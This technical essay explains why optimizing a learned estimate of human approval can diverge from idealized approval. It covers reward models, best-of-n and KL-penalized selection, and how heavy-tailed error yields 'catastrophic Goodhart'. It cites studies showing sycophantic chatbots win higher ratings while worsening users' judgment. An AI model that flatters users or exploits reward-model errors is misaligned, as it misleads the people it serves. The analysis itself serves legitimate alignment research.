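# Why learned estimates of human approval can diverge from idealized approval at the extremes

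## What is being compared when a model estimates human approval?

Developers of AI systems often need a number for how much people would approve of something a system might write or do. They cannot have a panel of people judge every draft of every answer, so they train a model to predict the panel's judgment. That prediction then determines which draft a user sees, or which habits further training strengthens. It can be very accurate in ordinary cases. But when a system searches a great many options for the one with the highest predicted approval, it finds options that the model overrates as well as options that people would like. This general worry is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes Strathern's 1997 wording of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

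The true target is *idealized approval*, V, which is how strongly people would approve of an option if they were informed and had reflected well. *Rated approval*, A, is the approval people actually express when asked, even if they have overlooked or misunderstood something. The *learned estimate*, U, is the score a trained model gives the option as its prediction of approval. The *error*, X, is the learned estimate minus idealized approval, so U = V + X.

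That equation assumes nothing. X may be random or systematic, tiny for most options and huge for a few, and it may depend on V itself. Nearly all the disagreement about what strong optimization does comes down to what one believes about X. (One can also doubt whether V has a definite value for options that nobody has ever judged. For now, suppose it has.)

### Two ways to be wrong

The error has two parts:

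X = (U − A) + (A − V)

The difference between a model's estimate of human approval (U) and idealized approval (V) has two parts. U − A is the model's error in predicting the approval raters actually give (A). A − V is the difference between that approval and what the same raters would give if they were informed and had reflected.

Suppose someone ignores a friend's messages for a week, falls out with the friend, and asks a chatbot whether they behaved badly. People in this position give an average of 8 out of 10 to a reply saying they did nothing wrong, but they would give it 5 after hearing the friend's side and thinking it over. A model with few ratings to learn from predicts 9. Its error is 4 points, of which 1 is misprediction and 3 are the gap between the raters' actual and considered scores. A million more ratings of such replies could bring the prediction down to 8, but not to 5, because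 nothing in the ratings indicates the considered score. More data can even make the prediction worse. If a model underestimated the appeal of flattery and happened to predict 5, learning the raters' taste more exactly would raise its prediction to 8, which is 3 points too high.

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. In both a hypothetical and a live-interaction study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's ability and morality. Yet its responses could worsen their judgment. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such responses made users more confident in their own position and less willing to repair a relationship, and that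 sycophantic help could keep people from correcting misconceptions in a technical task. People who knew about these effects would probably not give sycophantic responses the higher rating.

Changing what the raters know does shrink A − V. *RLHS* (2025) describes a training method that shows evaluators simulated consequences of advice before they give feedback on it. Across three consultancy tasks, this method produced significantly better outcomes for users than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. A rater who has seen how things turned out is better informed, though not necessarily more reflective, so this hindsight probably moves A some of the way toward V.

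Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes much the same distinction using different letters. T is the target that designers formally give a system, hoping it matches V, the target they intend. U is the system's current estimate of T. U converges on T as the system learns more, but this does not remove any region where T is higher than V, and a capable optimizer will still seek it out.

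### How a model comes by its estimate

One common source of U is a *reward model*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the answers that annotators prefer tend to score higher. In the usual set-up, the predicted probability that annotators prefer answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero, and U and V must be put on a common scale before one can be subtracted from the other. Developers then use the reward model to train a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kwa and colleagues list insufficient data and human biases among the reasons the learned reward always misses desired behavior to some degree. Insufficient data contributes to U − A, the gap between estimated and actual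 approval, while human biases contribute to A − V, the gap between actual and idealized approval.

Researchers can also skip the comparisons and ask a language model for a judgment. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, using 555 scenarios that paired 37 behaviors with 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. About 40 Americans had rated the appropriateness of each scenario from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings explained 89% of the variance in these averages and came closer to them than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. GPT-5 later reached 91%.

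These numbers are impressive, but they concern only U and A. They are also averages over everyday situations, and individual errors affect an optimizer's results more than the average does. GPT-4.5 estimated approval of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. It estimated running in one's own room at 8.03, while people rated it 5.15. An accuracy score penalizes underestimates and overestimates alike, but a search for high scores favors overestimates, so it would select running over waving. A second model would not necessarily catch the mistake, because Strimling and colleagues found that different models' errors were correlated.

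A model's ratings can correlate closely with human ratings and still miss something important, even within a single story. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five language models a story that other researchers had already tested on people. In its four versions, a physician either keeps silent about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across these versions, the character ratings of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, correlated with human ratings at 0.92. Yet it rated the physician who kept silent and the one who went public almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale. All five models also rated a physician who reported the fraud as keener to help others than one who kept silent, while people did not.

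Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested models on deliberately unfamiliar cases. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words in each, which altered the meaning but kept the text similar. Four models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original items and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. On a scale from −4 to +4, people rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 and a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81.

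The models in that experiment are old, and current ones may well read the word "rightfully" correctly, so I would not rely on the particular failures. But the limits of the original 30 items are still relevant, because near-perfect agreement on them did not reveal that the model gave a near-top score to an option people disapproved of.

### Three ways to optimize

Optimizing here means selecting options by their learned estimates of human approval. Three forms of selection are common in the literature.

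The simplest selection method is *best-of-n*, in which a system draws n options, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate where the winner falls when all the options the system could draw are ranked by estimate, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The winner's rank u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for n = 1, about 47% for n = 64, and over 99% for n = 500. A benchmark that averages over all options gives the top percentile a weight of 1%, while best-of-64 gives it almost half. A reward model can therefore pass the benchmark comfortably and still have a defect in the top percentile that strongly affects what users see.

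*Threshold selection* keeps every option whose estimate is at least some value t and picks one of them at random. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses it as its basic model of selection pressure. It suits a system that accepts any option that is good enough, and it is convenient for proofs because the expected outcome is a single conditional average, the mean of V given that U ≥ t.

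*Training with a KL penalty* is the form closest to RLHF. Training changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, and a penalty discourages it from straying too far from the original model. KL divergence measures the straying. If P(x) is the probability of output x under the new model and Q(x) its probability under the original, the divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. Training then aims to maximize

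average U − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of moving away. The ideal solution has a simple form: it multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, an output that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 2.7 over it. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true and a spurious component and shows that the spurious component contributes a multiplier of its own, which can come to dominate as the penalty weakens.

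A larger n, a higher t and a smaller β all mean stronger optimization. These procedures optimize U without access to V, so V increases with U only as far as the relation between them holds.

### Light and heavy tails

Strong selection draws on the top end of a distribution, so its results depend heavily on how fast that end thins out. The *tail* of a distribution is the part far from its typical values. In a *light* tail, probability falls at least exponentially fast, so very large values are very rare. Human height is the standard example, since most adults are within ten inches of the average and no adult is ten times as tall as another. Wealth, by contrast, can differ between people by many orders of magnitude.

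*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a distribution as *heavy-tailed* if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution. This means that for every μ > 0, the ratio of Pr(X > x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows. A heavy tail will therefore at some point lie far above any exponential curve, however slowly that curve declines.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses human height to illustrate a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. If Americans' heights followed a power law and still averaged 1.7 meters, about 180 million people would be only 17 centimeters tall, some 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would mostly pass short people and, rarely, a giant whose height alone changed the average.

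If the model's error X is heavy-tailed, a tester who samples a few hundred options may see only small errors, even though the model enormously overrates a few of the millions of other options. Searching for the option with the highest estimated approval U is a good way to find those few.

### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The ideas behind the analysis of learned approval estimates are more recent. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) noted that people at the extreme of a predictor, such as height, are seldom equally extreme on the outcome it predicts, such as skill at basketball. Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's Curse" applied this point to AI, arguing that an optimizer pursuing a proxy U for human values V will tend to select options where U is higher than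 V, even without any ill will.

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four types, which he and David Manheim described more formally the following year. Two of them require only selection on an imperfect measure. *Regressional Goodhart* is the loss that occurs because selecting for a high estimate also selects for upward error. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches options where the old relation between estimate and target no longer holds. *Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone intervenes on the measure without affecting the goal, and *adversarial Goodhart* when other agents exploit the measure for their own ends. *New paper*, Garrabrant's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates these last two with a person who takes up basketball to grow taller and a hopeful player who lies about his height. Both can matter for AI systems, but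 a search over a fixed estimate can go wrong without either.

Naming the types does not establish how much damage they do. According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which Goodhart's Curse applies. Later work, including that of Kwa and colleagues, has tried to supply them. The natural point of comparison is the *baseline*, the average idealized approval of an option drawn without any selection. If U tracks V well over ordinary options, does the V of the chosen option keep rising as the search for the highest U grows stronger, or does it stall, or fall to the baseline or below? And does anyone know enough about X to say which of these is likely, rather than merely possible?

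## Why does the option with the highest estimate fall short of the best option?

In the mildest case, the error X is random noise that averages zero, has the same spread for every option, and is independent of V. Even then, the option with the highest estimate is usually not the best one, and its estimate is usually too high. Both facts follow from ordinary statistics, and neither implies that strong optimization makes outcomes worse.

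### The larger pool just below the top

Lewis started from a pattern in everyday data. In tennis, the fastest serves on record belong to strong players who were not the champions of their day, though the champions also serve fast. A hidden trade-off could explain this, since a player who perfects the serve may neglect the rest of the game. Lewis thought such trade-offs were probably common, but it would be odd if every pair of correlated quantities had one, and the pattern appears even without them.

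A scatter plot can show each option's estimate U on the horizontal axis and its idealized approval V on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations from their averages. (The standard deviation measures spread. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If U and V are normal and correlated, the points form a tilted elliptical cloud. A search for the highest U moves toward the cloud's right edge. An ellipse has no sharp corner at the top right, so its rightmost point is lower than its topmost point. The gap depends on the correlation ρ, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when U and V have no linear relation. If an ellipse in this cloud reaches 3 standard deviations to the right and 3 upward, its rightmost point has a height of 3ρ, or 2.7 when ρ = 0.9.

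Lewis also explains the pattern by counting people. In his toy model, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normal and equally important, with no trade-offs between them. If 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and around 500 are 3 above, the average total is 4 in the smaller group and 3 in the larger. But the larger group has many more chances to include someone exceptionally conscientious. The most conscientious of 500 people is typically about 3.04 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.54 for the most conscientious of 10. The richest person in the larger group therefore has a total of about 6.04, while the richest in the smaller group has about 5.54.

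The same thing happens with estimates of approval. A few answers get extraordinary scores and many more score slightly lower. The best answer is probably in the larger group, but nobody can tell from the scores which one it is. Someone who must choose on intelligence alone should still pick from the 10, since their average is higher.

### Is anything special about the tail?

The correlation between U and V is weaker within any narrow range of U, not only at the extremes, because narrowing the range removes most of the variation in U and leaves the noise as large as before. If U and V are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9 over all options, the correlation is only about 0.15 among options in the middle tenth by estimate. It is about 0.65 in the top tenth, because estimates there spread over a wider range, and about 0.54 in the top hundredth.

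So a weak correlation among the finalists is no evidence that the relation between U and V has changed. In this model, the relation is the same in every slice. An option whose estimate is one standard deviation higher has a V that is 0.9 standard deviations higher on average.

The argument from the number of rivals still holds despite the objection. Near the middle of the distribution, options with slightly lower U are about as common as options with a given U. Near the top they are much more common, and because each has its own noise, some will have a higher V than the leader. This matters for an optimizer because it always chooses at the top. Lewis's phrase "the tails come apart" is accurate in that the option with the highest U may not have the highest V, but a high U is still evidence of a high V.

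### What the noise costs

The normal case is simple enough to work out in full. Let V have an average of 0, which is then the baseline, and a standard deviation of 1. Let X be independent normal noise. An option whose estimate is k standard deviations above the average estimate then has an average V of

ρ × k

(Lewis's geometric version of this rule has R², the share of variance explained, where it needs the correlation itself. An estimate 4 standard deviations up implies an outcome 2 up when the correlation is 0.5, which explains a quarter of the variance and not half.)

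In best-of-n selection, the chosen option's estimate is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Its V is therefore ρ × m on average. But V is also standard normal, so the best option in the batch, which a perfect judge would choose, has an average V of m.

There is no exact formula for m, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a good approximation for n up to 100 million:

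m ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This gives 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.87 for a million, where the exact figure is nearer 4.86.

The estimate U is V plus noise, so it has a larger spread than V. Its standard deviation is 1/ρ, and the winning estimate averages m/ρ. The winning estimate therefore exceeds the option's true value by m × (1/ρ − ρ) on average. The results below are for ρ = 0.9, in standard deviations of V, and are rounded separately.

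| Options drawn | V of the best option | V of the chosen option | Estimate of the chosen option | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 2.79 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 3.60 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 5.40 | 1.03 |

The shortfall grows from 0.32 at a thousand options to 0.49 at a million, and the overestimate grows too. Yet the chosen option keeps getting better, and on average it has 90% of the V of the best one, however many options there are. With a million options, the chosen one has an average V of 4.38. A perfect judge would need only about 100,000 options to reach that, so judging a million options with this much noise is about as good as judging a random tenth of them perfectly. The noise wastes a lot of computing, but its effect is far from catastrophic.

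A correlation of 0.9 is a plausible assumption for familiar material. GPT-4.5's estimates of everyday norms explained 89% of the variance in Strimling and colleagues' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94. The correlation with idealized approval, rather than rated approval, could be lower.

Even with a much worse estimate, the chosen option's average V rises with the number of options. With ρ = 0.3, it is about 0.97 for a thousand options and 1.46 for a million. It rises slowly, because m grows only about as fast as the square root of 2 ln n, but it has no ceiling in this model. With ρ = 0.9 and a thousand options, the chance that the chosen option is worse than the baseline is far below one in a million.

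### Being disappointed and doing worse

The winning estimate in a batch of a thousand averages 3.60, of which 2.92 is V and 0.68 is error. The error averages zero over all options, but it is positive on average in the winner because an option can get a high estimate by being good or by being overrated, and the winner is usually both to some degree. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. With normal noise, error makes up on average a fixed share of the winner's estimate above the mean, equal to the noise's share of the variance in U. For ρ = 0.9, that share is 19%, however many options the search covers.

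Decision analysts call this overestimate the *optimizer's curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate of the chosen option tends to be too high. The auction version is called the *winner's curse*. If many bidders each bid their honest guess of an item's worth, the winner probably guessed too high.

The overestimate and the shortfall can each occur without the other. Suppose three options have exactly equal value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 0.85 too high on average. Someone who trusts it will be disappointed but will lose nothing by choosing that option, because the other two are no better.

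Lewis's toy model gives the opposite result. If intelligence serves as the estimate of wealth, the people at +4 have an average wealth of exactly 4, so someone who picks one of them should not expect to be disappointed. The person picked will still usually be poorer than the richest person in the population. The results differ because wealth in the toy model is the estimate plus factors the estimate leaves out, whereas a learned score is often the true value plus error. A developer therefore can't tell whether better answers were available just by checking whether the top-scoring answers are as good as their scores.

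Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart, the effect of this kind of noise, by far the most benign of his four types and also the hardest to avoid. When it is the only problem, he advised choosing the option with the highest estimate anyway. That option's value will probably fall short of its estimate, but every option with a lower estimate has a lower expected value. If the spread of the noise is known, shrinking the estimates can remove the overestimate, but shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change which option ranks highest.

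Lewis came to the same view about charities. The charity that a careful evaluator rates highest is unlikely to be the best of a large field, but the evaluator does not know which one is better, so "your best bet remains your estimate". Lewis suggested a few exceptions, such as splitting money among several charities sooner than one otherwise would, and thought the main lesson was to be less self-confident.

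The advice to take the top-scoring option depends on average V rising with U, even at the highest values of U. Independent normal noise with equal spread guarantees this. Errors with other distributions may not, and with some of them, options with the highest estimates are no better than options with average estimates.

### Agreement about rank

Much writing on this subject uses *tail dependence*, a measure of whether two quantities reach their extremes together, which can make the normal case look more alarming than it is. Some share of the options in the top fraction q by estimate are also in the top fraction q by true value. The coefficient of upper tail dependence is the limit of that share as q shrinks to zero. It is 1 if the two top groups fully overlap in the limit, and 0 if the overlap disappears.

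For normal variables, the coefficient is 0 at every correlation below 1. Liu (2025), in *Why Gaussian Copulas Look Dense at Corners but Have Zero Tail Dependence*, explains that this confuses people because a plot of two correlated normal variables by rank does have extra density in the corner where both are high. But the coefficient is a limit. As the cutoff for "extreme" rises, the share of one variable's extreme values that are also extreme in the other falls to zero, though slowly when ρ = 0.9.

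| Options selected by estimate | Share also in the same top fraction by V | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69% | 1.58 |
| Top 1% | 54% | 2.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 44% | 3.03 |
| Top millionth | about 25% | 4.45 |

The values in the middle column approach zero, and those in the right-hand column grow without limit. Three quarters of the options in the top millionth by estimate are not in the top millionth by V, but most of them fall only slightly short. The cutoff for the top millionth by V is 4.75 standard deviations, and the average V of all the options in the top millionth by estimate, including those that clear the cutoff, is 4.45.

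*Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, a 2026 essay on whether good traits go together in AI models, moves too quickly from rank to value. It describes a proxy and a goal that correlate in the body of the distribution but not in the tail, so that hard optimization leads to a region where the two are no longer related. Its formal footnote supports this with the zero tail dependence of normal variables. But in the normal case the relation holds everywhere, since each further standard deviation of estimate brings the same gain in V as the one before it.

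According to the essay, heavy tails alone do not produce positive tail dependence, since two independent heavy-tailed quantities have none. Something must push both quantities to extremes at once, such as a shared cause or one success that makes the next easier. The essay's example is the 2008 financial crisis, when assets that had seemed unrelated fell together. Even a positive tail dependence coefficient would not guarantee good outcomes. If half of the options with the highest estimates were the best in existence and the other half were disasters, the coefficient would be 0.5, but their average outcome could still be dreadful.

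### How often one option tops both lists

The same footnote contains a plain mathematical error, which is worth correcting because it makes a good estimate look useless. It gives the chance that the option with the highest U also has the highest V as 1/n in the limit, which is what one would get by picking an option at random. For positively correlated normal variables the chance does shrink to zero, but much more slowly than that. Up to logarithmic factors it shrinks as

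n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ))

The exponent comes from estimating how often one option tops both lists. With U and V each measured in its own standard deviations, such an option needs both to reach roughly t, the highest of n normal draws, where t² is about 2 ln n. If both are at least t, so is their average. The average has variance (1+ρ)/2, so the chance that it exceeds t is about e^(−t²/(1+ρ)), or n^(−2/(1+ρ)) after substituting t² = 2 ln n. The average gets that high mostly when U and V are high together, so using the average alone changes the estimate little. Any of the n options could top both lists, so multiplying by n gives the exponent 1 − 2/(1+ρ) = −(1−ρ)/(1+ρ). With ρ = 0 this is −1, which gives the 1/n rate again.

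The logarithmic factors come from research on record-breaking. *Records from a multivariate normal sample* (Gnedin, 1998) studies the chance that the newest item in a sequence beats all earlier ones on every measure. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (Hwang and Tsai, 2010) quotes the result as a rate of n^(−α) × (log n)^((α−β)/2). For two correlated normal variables, α is 2/(1+ρ) and β is 2. *On functional records and champions* (Dombry, Falk and Zott, 2015) calls an item that ranks first on every measure the champion, and shows that the chance of having one among n items is n times the chance that the last item beats all earlier ones on every measure. Multiplying the rate by n gives the exponent derived above, together with a factor of (log n)^(−ρ/(1+ρ)).

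The mistaken rate probably comes from reading too much into a true theorem. *Maxima of A Triangular Array of Multivariate Gaussian Sequence* (2014) notes that the highest U and the highest V in a sample become independent in the limit as the sample grows, for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, prove that under mild conditions, the chance that the same option has both the highest U and the highest V tends to zero if and only if the limiting maxima are independent. This result doesn't establish how fast the chance falls, so it doesn't show that the option with the highest U is no more likely than any other to have the highest V.

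The essay refers readers to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that also gives the 1/n limit. The page's simulations of normal variables do not fit that limit. With a correlation of 0.25, the same item came first on both measures in 17.9% of samples of 10 and 11.1% of samples of 20. Doubling the sample multiplied the chance by 0.62, compared with 0.50 under a 1/n rule and 0.63 under the rate from the record literature. The page also derives a formula for a different joint distribution, which it uses to approximate the normal one. Under that distribution, the chance does fall in proportion to 1/n, and at a correlation of 0.5 it is 2/(n+1). However, extreme values of the two measures are less closely linked in that distribution than in the normal one, and its simulated chance at 20 items was only 7.7%.

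With a correlation of 0.9, the page's simulations imply an even chance that the option with the highest estimate is also the best when there are around 70 options. By the corrected rate, going from a thousand options to a million roughly halves that chance, whereas a 1/n rate would divide it by a thousand. To keep the chance steady, a developer would need a better estimate for each larger search. *Maxima of A Triangular Array* cites a 1989 result by Hüsler and Reiss that the two maxima, here the highest estimate and the highest true value, can stay dependent if the correlation ρ rises toward 1 at a suitable rate as the sample grows. Specifically, 1 − ρ must shrink in proportion to 1/ln n, so a correlation of 0.9 at a thousand options would have to become about 0.95 at a million.

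For most purposes, a user doesn't need the single best answer out of a million. Finding it matters only if the second-best answer is worth nothing. A user who gets an answer 4.38 standard deviations above the baseline has little reason to mind that another was at 4.86.

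## How does the shape of the error decide what strong selection finds?

The reassuring results of those calculations depend on the noise being normally distributed. If the noise has a heavier tail, the winner of a very large search can be worth no more than an option picked at random, even when the noise averages zero and is independent of V.

### Two ways to reach a high estimate

Some ways of splitting an estimate of 10 into idealized approval and error are far more probable than others, though nobody can tell the actual split from the estimate alone.

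Suppose the value V and the error X are independent and both standard normal. The joint density of a pair (v, x) is then proportional to e^(−(v² + x²)/2). An estimate of 10 could come from v = 5 and x = 5, where the exponent is −25, or from v = 0 and x = 10, where it is −50. The even split is therefore e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as probable as pure error, so a very high estimate is good evidence of a high value.

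Now let X follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has a power-law tail. The chance of exceeding x eventually falls only as 1/x³. An error of 10 is then just 14 times less probable than an error of 5, while a V of 5 is still about 270,000 times less probable than a V of 0. Pure error is therefore about 20,000 times as probable as the even split. Selecting for still higher estimates mostly finds larger errors attached to ordinary options.

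The result depends on how quickly probability falls with each extra unit. In a normal distribution, each unit reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before, so the most likely way to reach a high total is to split it between V and X. In a power law, that factor shrinks. An error of 100 is only about 1.2 times as probable as an error of 105, so making a large error larger barely reduces its probability.

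### Three outcomes when value has a ceiling

The simplest case has only good options (V = 1) and bad ones (V = 0), equally common, with the same error distribution for both. An option with estimate s is either a good one with an error of s − 1 or a bad one with an error of s. If p is the density of the error, the odds that the option is good are

p(s − 1) / p(s)

For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, these odds are e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit as s increases. The density of a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 falls by a factor of e for each unit of distance from its center, so the odds are e for every estimate above 1, and the probability of a good option is e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. For Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the odds are ((3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²))², which tends to 1 as s grows.

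| Estimate | Chance the option is good: normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

So extreme selection leads to 1, to 0.73, or back to the baseline of 0.5, depending only on the tail of the error.

Gui and colleagues prove that these are the three possible outcomes whenever V is bounded and independent of X, the density of X is smooth enough, and the tail settles into a steady pattern. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, far out in the upper tail. Under ever stronger selection, the average V of the chosen option tends to

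average of V·e^(λV) / average of e^(λV)

where both averages run over unselected options. Normal errors have an infinite λ, and V goes to its maximum. Power laws and other heavy tails have a λ of zero, every weight becomes 1, and V returns to the baseline. A Laplace distribution of scale b has λ = 1/b and gives a plateau somewhere in between. A scale of 3 would lower the plateau in the example from 0.73 to 0.58.

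When errors have heavy tails, enlarging the search can start to make results worse at a surprisingly small size, which the limits alone don't show. In the good-or-bad example, Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n performs best at n = 5 for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom, at 11 with three degrees, and at 22 to 24 with five. With three degrees and a scale of 1, the winner is good about 72% of the time at n = 11, 66% at 100, 58% at 1,000 and 52% at 100,000. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the figure is about 97% at n = 1,000 and still rising.

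A high overall correlation does not remove the decline. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 options, with V spread evenly over a range and correlations between estimate and value from 0.5 to 0.95. Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at every correlation, though at higher correlations it was smaller and came at a different n. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution looks almost normal, V kept rising up to n = 512. It must eventually fall, because the tail is still a power law, but only in searches larger than those simulated.

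When the error is independent of V, average V rises with the estimate, whatever the distribution of V, if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave. More selection is then always safe. Concavity means that each further unit of error reduces the density by at least as large a factor as the unit before. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but mixing in even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors breaks it. With a smaller share, average V still returns to its baseline, only at a higher estimate, which is one reason we can learn so little about the tail from finite samples.

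### When value has no ceiling

Kwa and colleagues study the case where V can be arbitrarily high. They model optimization as threshold selection and let the threshold t grow. Both of their threshold theorems require V and X to be independent and V to have a finite mean.

The favorable one, Theorem 6, assumes that V has no upper bound and that

Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) → 0

As selection gets stronger, the average idealized approval (V) of the selected options grows without limit if large errors become rare fast enough. This holds whether V's own tail is heavy or light. The condition is that the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of an error above t, approaches zero as t grows. For a standard normal error, this ratio is already about 0.003 at t = 5.

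In Theorem 5 the error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of X, the chance that their sum exceeds x must approach twice the chance that X alone exceeds x. In other words, a very large total almost always comes from one very large term. V's tail must also be lighter than X's by enough that, for some p > 1,

t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0

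The average V of the selected options then tends to the baseline, which is its average with no selection, even as the estimate rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The factor t^p is needed because an option that clears the threshold through V alone adds at least t to the total, so such options must be considerably rarer than one in t for their effect on the average to disappear. The proof splits the possible values of V into four ranges. For a threshold of 25, the boundaries might be −4, 4 and 21. Values below −4 are rare. When V is between −4 and 4, the error X has to supply between 21 and 29, and a subexponential tail is so flat there that the threshold hardly favors one value of V in this range over another. Between 4 and 21, V and X would both have to be fairly large, which is less likely than one huge error. Above 21, V could reach the threshold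 with little or no help from the error, but its tail is too light for that to happen often.

Exponential tails fall between the cases covered by the two theorems, because each further unit of error is rarer by the same factor. If X has an exponential upper tail of scale 1 and V is standard normal, the weights e^V from the earlier formula imply that the average V levels off at 1, one standard deviation above its mean, as selection gets stronger. Selecting on V itself would keep raising that average.

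### What if value is heavy-tailed too?

The obvious objection to Theorem 5 is that it assumes only the error is heavy-tailed. Some outcomes may be enormously better than typical ones, as some inventions are, and a search for high estimates might find those instead of outcomes with large errors.

The theorem also holds with V and X swapped. If the two are independent and V has the sufficiently heavier tail, then V accounts for nearly all of an extreme estimate, while X returns to its ordinary average.

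When V and the error have similar tails, the average V is a poor summary of what selection finds. Suppose the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t³ for both, but large values of V are a hundred times rarer than equally large errors. Among options whose estimates exceed a large t, about 99% score highly because of a huge error and have ordinary value, while about 1% are as good as they look. That 1% gets better as t rises, so the average V grows without limit, even though almost everyone who takes the top-scoring option gets something ordinary. Whether this counts as success depends on how many times one gets to choose.

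The strength of the objection also depends on what V measures. A person rating their approval from 0 to 10 can't go above 10, however informed and reflective they are. If idealized approval has a ceiling, its upper tail cannot be heavy, and the three outcomes for bounded value apply. A V that counted lives saved or money earned might well be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with heavy-tailed profits, and warn that clipping its rewards would remove its incentive to consider huge gains and losses.

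### Back to the baseline, but no further

Independent error, however heavy its tail, cannot push the average V of the selected options below the baseline, so the theorem is milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical essay that also proves the two threshold results, gives a short argument. If the error X is fixed at some value x, an option clears the threshold t when V is at least t − x. The average of V above any cutoff is at least its overall average. Because X is independent of V, this holds for every x, and therefore also when all the errors are pooled.

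The argument holds at every threshold, not only in the limit. It also applies to best-of-n and to the ideal solution of KL-penalized training, where that solution exists. Both give more weight to options with higher estimates, which is equivalent to mixing threshold selections of different strictness. Each of those selections has an average at or above the baseline, so the mixture does too.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful, and tie the distinction to the error's tail. The argument above allows for harm in this sense. In the Student-t example, going from 11 options to 100,000 lowers the chance of a good winner from 72% to 52%, which is still above the 50% chance without any searching.

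A return to the baseline can still be serious, because developers select among a model's outputs when they are dissatisfied with the unselected ones. But for selection to give worse results than choosing at random, the error must depend on V.

### Training with a KL penalty

Threshold selection only roughly approximates how developers train chatbots. In RLHF, developers add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original, where they hope the reward model is reasonably accurate. Kwa and colleagues' other four theorems address whether this penalty protects V.

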